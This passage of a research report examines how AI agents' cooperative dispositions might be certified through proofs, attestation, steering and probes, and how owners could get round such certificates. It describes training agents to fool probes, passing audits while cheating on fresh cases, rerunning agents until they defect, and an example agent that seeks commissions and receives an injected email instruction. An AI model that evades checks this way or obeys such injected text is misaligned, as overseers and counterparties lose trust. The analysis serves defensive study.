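This holds for every z. If the seller had claimed (7, 7), the left side would be 7 + 7z, and the two sides would be equal only at z = 1. Since z comes from an enormous range and the seller can't choose it, a false claim has almost no chance of passing. For large tables, this check takes far fewer operations than repeating the multiplication. A full proof combines many such checks with others for the steps that aren't multiplications, and uses commitments to hide the numbers.

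Two recent systems show how much computation these proofs have required. Wang's ZK-DeepSeek is a version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 adapted for proofs. Wang tested individual components without using a GPU for the proofs, and proving a single matrix multiplication for 24 tokens took 57 hours. About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights, which later runs can reuse. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs in a chain. Its figures for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, are projections from measurements on smaller networks.

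Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Sable proves a model's complete reply on one GPU. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg gives the figures for both.

| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix multiplication in DeepSeek-V3, 24 tokens | 57 hours | 32–36 KB | Yes |
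| NanoZK | One pass through GPT-2 Small | 14 minutes (projected) | 83 KB | Yes |
| Sable | A reply from Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens in all | 92.5 seconds | 135 MB | No |
| FlashProve | One token from Llama 4 Maverick after up to 1,024 tokens of text | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

Sable's proof costs about 6 cents and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That would be fine for a bicycle that a courier will collect in the evening, but not for agents that trade many times a second. Proofs can also cover more than one reply. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a complete run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds.

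The fast systems have limitations that matter for a promise. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Sable does, and its seed depends on a number the client supplies, so the owner can't simply choose a convenient draw. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

Both also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. An owner would have to use this version in the actual deal and retest the steering vector and the probe on it, since a vector or threshold tuned on the original may not work as well.

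### Proving a steering step or a probe score

No published system appears to have proved a steered run, but ZK-DeepSeek includes the necessary operation, a method for proving that a model added a committed list of constants to its activations. In the earlier example of steering, the vector was (3, 1) and the coefficient 2, so the owner would commit to (6, 2) and prove that the activations (1, 1) became (7, 3). This would add very little computation, since steering one layer of a typical 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4,000 additions per token, compared with billions of multiplications for the rest of the model.

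Probe scores are closer to being provable in practice. Liao and colleagues produced proofs for the scores of reward models, which are language models that rate an answer instead of writing one. A reward model's last step multiplies the final token's activations by learned weights and adds up the results, as a simple probe does. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

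To verify a probe on the seller's agent, the proof would still have to establish which text the model read, because it currently begins after the model has converted the text into activations. It would also have to show that the score came from the same run that wrote the message. Otherwise, a seller could obtain the score by feeding the message back to the model with an innocent prompt. Liao and colleagues produced proofs for a version of the reward model that ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original in 93.5% to 99% of cases. That is fairly good for ranking answers, but it may be too imprecise for a probe whose threshold is meant to flag only 1% of honest agents.

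Proofs that save work by checking only part of the computation fit steering poorly. Song's method checks random samples, so the provider can keep running the ordinary model instead of a whole-number copy. Its default settings guarantee only that less than half of the computation, weighted by compute, is wrong. This is aimed at providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model. A seller who drops the steering vector saves nothing and alters a tiny part of the computation, so the guarantee doesn't cover this. NanoZK's option of checking only the most sensitive layers similarly misses changes in the other layers. Either system would always have to check the steering step and the step that uses its result. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) suggests a more suitable kind of sampling, which follows a random path from the output back to the input,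 passing through every layer, including the steered one.

### How a valid certificate can mislead

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their proof of guardrail execution as a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, so a developer could prove that it ran and still let nearly half of such content through. Users can check the proof only if the guardrail's code is public, which also lets a malicious developer study it for ways around the guardrail.

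A probe has the same weakness, because a seller who knows which probe the buyer relies on can train the agent to fool it. An auditor could perhaps give the probe to the enclave as a secret input, so that the seller runs it without seeing it. But a seller who can test many agents and see each score would still gradually learn what passes.

A certificate can also rest on test cases that don't represent how the model behaves elsewhere. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) studies audits in which a company uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that its secret model is accurate or fair. The auditor picks a set of test cases, the company commits to a model, and a proof shows that the committed model does well on those cases. If the company sees the cases before it commits, it can design its training data around them. In one attack, a model passed with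 over 99% accuracy on the audit cases but scored under 30% on new cases from the same source. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't expose it. None of the attacks broke the cryptography, and six of the nine published schemes the paper examined were at least partly vulnerable.

The same could happen with an agent's cooperativeness. Suppose an auditor certifies that a steered agent kept its word in all 150 test deals. If the deals came from a public collection, the owner could have trained the agent to behave well in those deals and badly in others. Luck and colleagues propose reversing the order, so that the company commits to its model first and the auditor then draws fresh cases independent of the model and its training data. They also advise against reusing cases the company has seen. For a steered agent, the owner would have to commit to the vector,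 the prompt and the probe as well as the weights before the auditor writes any test deals.

Their guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the audit cases, so an agent that can tell a real deal from a test could still cheat in the real one.

### What ran and what the agent intends

Attestation, replay and zero-knowledge proofs all show that certain weights and settings turned a certain input into a certain output. They don't show what those weights will do next. If the owner has trained a model to betray strangers in valuable deals, a proof that it ran is as valid as a proof that an honest model ran. Liao and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, where their method proves that a score is authentic but not that the model behind it is well trained.

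Unlike DUPOC's code, a language model's weights don't show when the model will cooperate. The buyer still has to infer that from a probe or tests, which can be wrong. The proof only ensures that the reading is real.

An authentic reading can still help the buyer a great deal. Suppose one seller in ten means to cheat, and the buyer relies on the probe that caught 94% of false denials with 2% false alarms, assuming it works equally well on promises. If sellers can forge their readings, every cheat passes, and the buyer faces a 10% risk of being cheated. If the readings are authentic, the cheats who pass are 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.6% of all sellers and the honest sellers who pass are 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2%, so only about 0.7% of those who pass are cheats. If a cheat takes 100 from the buyer, a buyer who plans to cooperate gets about 2.3 on average by dealing with a seller who passes, compared with 1 for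 walking away. With forged readings, the average would be about −7.

At these stakes, though, cheating still pays, because the probe's 6% miss rate is above the limit of about 2%. More sellers would therefore turn to cheating, and once they made up about a quarter of the market, buyers would do better to walk away even from sellers who pass. (Proofs that the agent has taken a particular action, such as paying a deposit, avoid the problem of intention.)

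### Models whose activations only the developer can see

An owner whose agent runs on a closed model usually can't add a steering vector or run a probe, so the model's developer would have to offer both, along with some form of proof. Two major cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, don't yet give customers hardware attestations for the models they use through the services' interfaces, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). FlashProve can hide a model's weights, but its published demonstration uses an open-weight model.

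A buyer learns less from a proof about a closed model than from one about an open model, even if the proof is perfect. Anyone can compute the commitment from an open model's published weights and test the model. If the weights are secret, the proof shows that the same weights ran each time, but the buyer has to trust someone else's account of how the model behaves.

The simplest alternative is for the AI company to sign a receipt stating which model, vector and coefficient it used for each message. Song rejects such receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect, which is a sound objection when a customer suspects the company of substituting a cheaper model. In the bicycle sale, however, the suspect is the seller. A large AI company has little to gain from lying about a single bicycle, so its receipt would be fairly good evidence of which settings ran.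 Its claims about how honest those settings make an agent deserve more suspicion, because it profits when people trust its agents.

The developer could commit to the weights and the steering vector and give an independent auditor confidential access to both. The auditor would then test the steered agent on fresh deals and publish the error rates next to the commitment. In each later deal, a receipt, an attestation or a proof would show that the agent used the same weights and vector. The auditor could also replay a sample of real deals if it received the prompts and random seeds. Buyers would have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, and the published error rates would apply only until the developer updated the model.

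The certificate covers only the run that produced a particular message, no matter who vouches for the settings. An owner might run the agent several times and send only the most useful result, or have a different agent act after the buyer has checked the certificate.

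## Joining the parts into a conditional commitment

The harm such tricks can do depends on how the agents use each other's certificates. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines steering, certificates and a conditional promise in one deal, so the protocol here is hypothetical. Each agent runs with cooperative steering if the other's certificate passes verification, and defects otherwise.

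### An invented protocol for the bicycle sale

1. The two owners agree on a launch program, a model, a steering vector and a coefficient. Each owner also publishes a commitment to its agent's prompt.
2. Each owner starts the launch program and sends the other a certificate, such as a remote attestation, that covers the program and all its settings.
3. Each launch program checks the certificate it receives. If the certificate is valid, the program adds the vector and has the model choose a move. If not, the program defects without running the model.
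4. Each owner's software carries out the move.

The owners can exchange certificates before either model runs, even though each agent's steering depends on the other agent's certificate. This is possible because each certificate covers the rule that the launch program will follow, not the branch it ends up taking.

Suppose a steered agent still defects 22% of the time, as Gemma-2B did on average in Chojnacki's experiment. That average comes from the fourth round of a repeated game, so it is only a placeholder for the rate in a single deal. If the two agents' choices are independent, both cooperate in 61% of deals, exactly one defects in 34%, and both defect in 5%. Each owner's expected payoff is then about 2.73 (0.61 × 3 + 0.17 × 5 + 0.17 × 0 + 0.05 × 1). A seller without a valid certificate faces a defector and gets at most 1.

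Without the check in step 3, the buyer's agent would cooperate 78% of the time with anyone. A seller that always defects would then earn 0.78 × 5 + 0.22 × 1 = 4.12, while the buyer would get 0.22, which is less than the 1 it could get by defecting. Agents steered to be agreeable had the same weakness. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a more extreme case from the game Among Us, in which two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors towards honesty reduced their win rate from 51% to 5% with one method and to 20% with another.

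Training can make a model's own cooperation conditional on how the other agent behaves. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes agents trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperate, but to defect against agents that always defect. These agents played repeated games and could respond to earlier moves. A single deal has no earlier moves, so the agent has to respond to the certificate instead.

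### When the owner overrides the agent

The certificate covers the model's output, but a courier comes only if someone books one. A dishonest seller could show the buyer an authentic decision to ship and then ship nothing. If the buyer runs the certified agent honestly, the average payoffs are these:

| What the seller's owner does | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the certified agent's move | 2.73 | 2.73 |
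| Sends no certificate and defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sends a valid certificate, then defects whatever the agent chose | 4.12 | 0.22 |

If both owners override their agents, they get 1 each. Overriding therefore earns 4.12 instead of 2.73 against an honest owner, and 1 instead of 0.22 against one who also overrides. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, now between the owners instead of their agents, and the certificates don't solve it.

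Imperfect steering does far less damage than an override. If both agents defect at rate d, each owner's expected payoff is 3 − d − d². This is 2.25 when d is 50%, and it stays above the payoff of 1 from refusing to take part until d reaches 100%. Steering errors hurt both sides equally often and neither owner can choose when they happen, whereas an override always favours the owner who makes it.

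The protocol can still work with some risk of overriding if the seller loses the deal when an attempt fails. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves the seller with 1. The seller's expected payoff is then 1 + 3.12s, which is more than 2.73 only if s is above about 55%. If cheating can take 100 from the victim, the threshold falls to 1.6%. Steering errors are also harder to accept at those stakes, because in a third of deals one of the honest owners would lose 99. Each would still average about 2.2, but only someone who makes very many deals could rely on that average.

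The surest remedy is to give the owner no chance to interfere, as in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), where the program that checks an agent's proposed action also carries it out.

### Running the agent until it defects

A seller who can't override the agent's decision may still be able to choose among several of its decisions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the seller could run the certified agent repeatedly and use the first run in which it defects. Every setting would match the certificate, and the output would be authentic. With a 22% chance of defection per run, this takes about 4.5 runs on average (1/0.22), and ten runs produce at least one defection 92% of the time. The seller then earns the same 4.12 as it would by overriding the agent.

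Better steering only slows the seller down. If the agent defects 2% of the time, the seller needs 50 runs on average to get a defection. The seller has to prove only the run it uses, and in Solberg's system a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, so each discarded run takes little time by comparison.

The remedy is to allow only one draw and have both owners set the randomness together. A model's random choices depend on a number called the seed, so fixing the seed fixes the output, apart from rounding differences. Each owner first sends a commitment to a secret random number. Then both reveal their numbers, and a hash of the two becomes the seed. Neither owner can choose a convenient seed, because each must commit before seeing the other's number. *VeriLLM* uses a similar order to choose which parts of a computation to audit. All the participants first commit to their results,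 and the seed comes from those commitments.

The seller must also commit to the prompt before learning the seed. Otherwise it could add a space or change a word, see what the agent does, and try again. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) identifies the same weakness in proofs that check only a random sample of a computation. If the sample depends only on material the worker chose, the worker can fake one part, look at the sample, and start over until the sample misses the fake.

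Whoever reveals their number second can work out the seed before the other party, and could then pretend that the connection failed. The launch program should treat a dropped connection as a missing certificate and defect. A seller whose agent is about to cooperate would then get 1 by dropping out and expect 0.78 × 3 = 2.34 by going ahead, so the seller gains by dropping out only if they can also predict that the buyer's agent will defect. If the buyer agreed to start again, every dropped connection would give the seller another seed.

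How the buyer checks the run also matters. *DiFR* found that when a verifier repeats a run with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and there are usually only two or three alternatives for the rest. This leaves a seller very little room to alter the output, but one disputed token is enough if it decides between cooperating and defecting. Fingerprints of the activations don't solve the problem alone, because they show only that the text and the activations are consistent with each other. A seller could write "defect" itself, run the model over that text, and produce a perfect fingerprint.

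The owners could also remove the randomness by having each model take its most likely move. If an agent's chance of defecting were 22% in every situation, it would then always cooperate. But if it always defects in about a fifth of situations and never in the others, its behavior would stay the same.

### Keeping the disposition until the act

Tang and colleagues define a commitment by who owes what to whom, on what condition, by what deadline, and what would release the debtor. A certificate for one run doesn't specify the deadline or the terms of release, and the agent could change between making the promise and having to act on it.

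The text it reads can cancel its steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, the effects of steering and context add up in the log-odds of a behaviour, which are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering coefficient, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and the researchers fit the other values to each model and behaviour. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The formula implies that enough opposing text can offset a steering vector, and that behaviour changes suddenly near the point where the two balance.

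Steering raised average cooperation from about 45% to 78% in Chojnacki's experiment, which multiplies the odds by about 4.3. If the formula applies to such averages, text that divides the odds by 4.3 would bring cooperation back to 45%, and text with twice that effect on the log-odds would reduce it to 16%. A commitment to a secret prompt doesn't show that the prompt is harmless, and much of what an agent reads arrives during the deal, including web pages that the agent's owner may control.

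A change in wording may be enough to make a model cooperate less. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, the larger models cooperated almost perfectly when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Cooperation fell to between 36% and 52% when the researchers renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" and presented the game as a neutral task. These models were unsteered, but a steering vector built from texts about cooperation could also depend on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

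The same study used a variant of steering that might resist an opposing prompt better. The researchers replaced the component of Llama-3-8B's activations along one direction with a fixed value, instead of adding a vector to the activations. This overwrites whatever the prompt contributed along that direction at that point. The method could set the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0% to 92.5% while the model still wrote fluently, but the researchers did not test it against prompts written to defeat it.

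Large models sometimes resist steering even without an opposing argument. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics while it answered questions. In one example, the model was asked about probability and steered towards body positions. It began with standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and returned to the question. It recovered like this in 3.8% of answers, and in 14.8% when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed it was going off-topic. The smaller models recovered in fewer than 1% of answers. A cooperative disposition is less conspicuous than an irrelevant topic, so a model might not resist it at all. But an instruction to get back on track looks innocent, so an auditor could easily overlook it.

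If the developer updates the model in the afternoon, a certificate for the morning's run is still accurate but doesn't cover the agent that will act. The buyer's program should therefore request a new certificate for the run that chooses the final action. Similarly, if the seller's agent delegates booking the courier to another agent, its own certificate doesn't cover that agent, so every agent in the chain needs one. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If three agents each do their part 78% of the time, the courier comes only 47% of the time.

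A long gap also gives an agent more history to read, which may make it less cooperative. In one of the social dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 86% of the time when its prompt showed one past round, 53% with ten rounds and 9% with 80. With no history, it never cooperated. Llama-4-Scout cooperated almost every time in the same game, whatever the length of the history, but in a trust game its cooperation fell from 54% to 10%. Longer histories may also contain more defections, so length alone may not be the cause. An owner could limit the effect by starting a fresh copy of the agent when it has to act, with a short, committed prompt that states the promise.

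After the agent makes a promise, other people may tell it to forget it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone told them to, not just the person they had made it to. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Giving the models a rule about who may release a promise corrected the tendency to obey anyone. A steered agent would need such a rule as well as its steering vector, because a cooperative agent might be especially willing to do what a bystander asks.

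### Making threats believable

Every conditional commitment contains a threat, if only to defect against those who don't meet the condition. An owner could use the same certificates to back much harsher threats. Many threats are hard to believe because, once the other side has refused, carrying them out would hurt the threatener and gain it nothing. A seller may threaten to turn down a low price, but if it would rather accept that price than lose the sale, it may well give in, and a buyer who expects this will keep offering the low price.

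In the earlier rice example, any price between $1 and $2 leaves both sides better off. If the seller's agent verifiably refuses anything under $1.90, the buyer has to choose between gaining ten cents and gaining nothing. If the buyer's agent also verifiably refuses to pay more than $1.10, there is no sale, and together they lose the dollar they could have shared.

Punishment works in a similar way. If an agent has a verified 78% chance of inflicting a loss of 10 on anyone who cheats it, the expected loss of 7.8 deters any cheating that would gain less than that. But the owner could attach the same disposition to a different condition and demand a payment of up to 7.8 from someone who has done nothing wrong, and the certificate would make that threat just as believable.

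*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes credible commitment as "dual-use", meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. One of its examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims have more reason to pay if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the files, so even a verified disposition to keep promises can help an extortionist. Lin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the ability to simulate other agents sometimes reduced welfare by making new threats possible.

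Commitment can also protect people from threats. An extorter gains little by threatening an agent that verifiably never gives in. But if the extorter has already committed to carrying out its threat, and its target has committed to refusing, both lose. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and Hammond and colleagues warn of this "commitment race".

Hammond and colleagues also warn about commitments that nobody can stop. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and designing agents that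 can renegotiate their commitments fairly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also suggests cancellation periods for valuable deals. But a threat is less believable if a person can call it off, so owners who rely on threats have a reason to take people out of the decision.

It's unclear how reliably steering could produce an aggressive agent, because Sun and Zhang got erratic results when they steered away from altruism. But fixing the component along one direction could make Llama-3-8B defect with near certainty. An owner who wants a dependable threat may not need steering, since a few lines of ordinary code can refuse every offer below a set price.

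### Revealing information only to those who won't exploit it

To prove an agent's disposition, an owner has to reveal information about the agent that the other side may exploit. For example, an extorter who knows when an agent gives in can tell how much to demand. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal private information only if the other side has committed not to misuse it.

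Their main example is two countries close to war over territory. The first country can offer to divide the land but doesn't know whether the second country's army is weak or strong. If the army is strong, the second country could let inspectors in to prove it and get a better offer. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the first country gains 1 by attacking the weak point and loses 2 by attacking the other place. It would lose 0.5 on average by guessing, so it won't attack blindly, but it would attack if an inspection revealed the weak point. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and they go to war.

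Often, being able to prove a fact is enough to get it disclosed. The owner of a bicycle in good condition will show it to buyers, who then assume the worst of sellers who refuse. Disclosure fails in the war example because proving a strength also reveals a weakness.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side submits a device that determines how that side acts and what it discloses, depending on the other side's device. The strong country's device would admit the inspectors only if the other country's device commits to a suitable division and to leaving the weak point alone. If the other country submits anything else, the strong country's device reveals nothing and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their own information from it.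 This includes outcomes in which every worthwhile deal succeeds, which ordinary bargaining rules can't guarantee when each side's limit is private.

Devices that recognise only each other would be as fragile as programs that cooperate only with exact copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also extend Oesterheld's simulating program. Their version usually simulates the other programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. This makes it slightly exploitable, but a player who submits a different program can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 5 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 0.10. The programs also get no information about how deep they are in a chain of simulations, so they can't cooperate only when simulated.

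A program's code may contain information its owner wants to protect, such as the lowest price a seller will accept. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest either separating the strategy's code from the private data or having each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. Inside the box, the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. They report only what their devices would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

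Suppose the bicycle's seller would accept as little as $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100. The copies could compare these limits and report a price of $90, or report that no deal is possible, without revealing either limit directly. They could also inspect each other's steering vectors and prompts, run a probe, and report only whether each agent passed. An owner unwilling to publish its agent's internals might accept this. But the box would have to limit repeated questions, because seven yes-or-no answers can identify a secret price among 128 possibilities.

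*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a simpler form of selective disclosure, in which an agent proves that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. This works for a fact that a computer can check exactly. A disposition is harder to verify, because the copy in the box has to judge what the other agent will do from a network's weights and activations. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents trained separately could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. They acknowledge that each side would still have to show that the code it shared governs what its agent does, and a report from inside the box can't prove that.

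## Binding an agent's actions instead of its disposition

An owner who can't prove how an agent will behave could instead make a breach impossible, or attach a penalty that outweighs the gain from it. The other side then doesn't need to know the agent's disposition. People have long dealt with strangers this way. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* points out that contracts and the institutions that enforce them let people cooperate without knowing one another's intentions.

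### Escrow, transfers and mediators

In escrow, a third party holds the money until an agreed event happens. In the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent would pay the escrow service, the seller's agent would book the courier, and the service would release the money when the courier reported delivery. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists escrow among the commitment devices that agents could use, along with legal contracts and assurance contracts. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter uses assurance contracts, which collect pledges only if enough people pledge.

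A contract can also change the payoffs through transfers. Suppose the two owners agree that an agent that defects alone pays x to the other. With the standard payoffs, a lone defector then gets 5 − x, so defecting against a cooperator stops paying once x is above 2. If x is 3, the game becomes:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

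Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. If enforcement works only with probability e, the average payment is e × x, so x has to be above 2/e. For a service that catches half of all breaches, x has to be above 4. If a cheat can take 100 from the victim, x has to be above 98/e, which is 196 for the same service. The owners can therefore make up for weak enforcement with larger deposits, if they can afford them, but they have no similar way to make up for a probe that misses too many defectors.

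A mediator makes the decision for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent has delegated, delegating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. If the other agent hasn't, delegating and defecting earn the same, so delegating is never worse than defecting. Tennenholtz's program achieves the same result by comparing texts, whereas a mediator only has to know who has delegated.

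### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points in four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods game, a Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each set a price between $2 and $5, and each gains by undercutting the other until both charge $2.

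In repeated play, the same agents kept meeting and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. They could still decline to accept the contract or delegate to the mediator.

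Payoffs in each game below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-earning models gradually replaced lower-earning ones.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not measured |
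| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, all these mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, though mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The large differences therefore come from how the models used them. With reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

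Contracts didn't benefit every model equally. In the Public Goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Both averages are imprecise, but they suggest that an enforceable contract can still be bad for an agent bound by it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

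The researchers' software carried out every transfer and every delegated move, so the experiment measured how well models choose and use enforceable terms. It didn't include similarity scores or any mechanism that sets or reads a disposition, so nobody has yet compared the two approaches directly.

Models do much worse when nothing enforces their agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and were then supposed to carry them out. They broke the contracts when it was convenient and left out contingencies they could easily have included. Their contracts were also worth less than those of a simple rule-based negotiator that makes concessions. The paper concludes that an economy of agents will need real institutional incentives.

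### Trusting the enforcer

Enforcement means agents must trust the enforcer instead of each other. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) draws its examples from blockchains, shared ledgers on which programs called smart contracts carry out payments automatically. Whoever sequences the transactions can see a trade coming and place their own just before it, at the trader's expense. An intermediary that vouches for agents' internal settings could also take bribes to misreport them, since no single agent could prove the fraud. The bribery risk applies equally to an auditor who certifies a steered agent.

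Penalties imposed after the fact can fail when a single breach pays enough. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss in a case where the gain from an exploit far exceeded the penalty.

An honest enforcer also needs accurate information. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement that depends on a building's physical condition, which a smart contract can't observe without a reliable source. In the bicycle sale, the courier can report that a box arrived, but the box might contain scrap metal. Chan and colleagues also warn that owners may get around a device built into the agent itself. An owner can shut down an agent whose weights were modified to make it take a certain action, and can do the same to an agent with a steering vector.

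### A proof with every action

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a range of agreements, from a few notes on a napkin to pages of legal language to executable code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is at the formal end and aims to block breaches before they happen, even if the agent is malicious.

In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, so the two sides agree on three constraints:

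- The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 fee in escrow. The agent works in a sealed environment and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to act. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to check that the Airlock runs the published software. Each action then goes through four steps:

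1. The agent proposes an action, such as a booking, together with a proof that it respects the constraints.
2. The Airlock works out exactly what the proof has to show, so the agent can't substitute an easier claim.
3. A small program checks the proof, which is written in Lean.
4. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If it isn't, nothing happens and the agent gets an error message.

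The required statement has roughly this form. Let v be what the agent can see, and let i be the proposed action. Then

for every situation s that fits v and satisfies the constraints, and every situation s′ that i could lead to from s, s′ also satisfies the constraints.

This covers hidden facts, every response an outside service might give, and moments when the action is half finished. Suppose the agent has already committed €900 and proposes a booking that can cost at most €600. The total can't exceed €1,500, so the proof is one line of arithmetic. If the new booking could cost €1,200, the total might reach €2,100, and no valid proof exists. The proof also has to allow for anything that might change while the Airlock checks it.

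The agency's agent in the example is untrustworthy. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. A language model that both sides chose in advance then rates the hotel 5. The agent asks for a better rating and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. Later, the agent gets an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock blocks these actions because their proofs fail, not because it detects the commission or the scam.

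When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the €300, and the family cannot withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets its €300 back.

The Airlock never examines the agent's weights or activations. This avoids the problem that made DUPOC fail, because a proof about a booking only has to cover that booking, not everything a neural network might do.

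The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The checker must accept only valid proofs, the Airlock must run as designed, and its own automatic steps must respect the constraints. The Airlock's models of the tools must include everything the tools can do, and its records must match the world. The agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. The constraints must express what the two sides want.

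The paper proves its guarantees under these assumptions but doesn't measure how long agents would take to find the proofs or what this would cost. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action would have been harmless. The Airlock also can't make an agent act. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, the family doesn't get a holiday, even though the agent broke no constraint.

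### What the contract leaves out

Even a perfectly enforced contract can go wrong because of what it omits. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The paper's own travel contract has similar gaps. For example, it requires a hotel for each night, but the three hotels could be in different towns.

The agent also has room to act in bad faith. If the Belvedere had been rated 7, the agent could have booked it for the commission and ignored a hotel rated 9 at the same price. It could also take the first hotel that qualifies, or give up on the visa once €300 no longer justified the paperwork. And if the family fell ill in the first week, the agent couldn't call off the trip under the listed terms.

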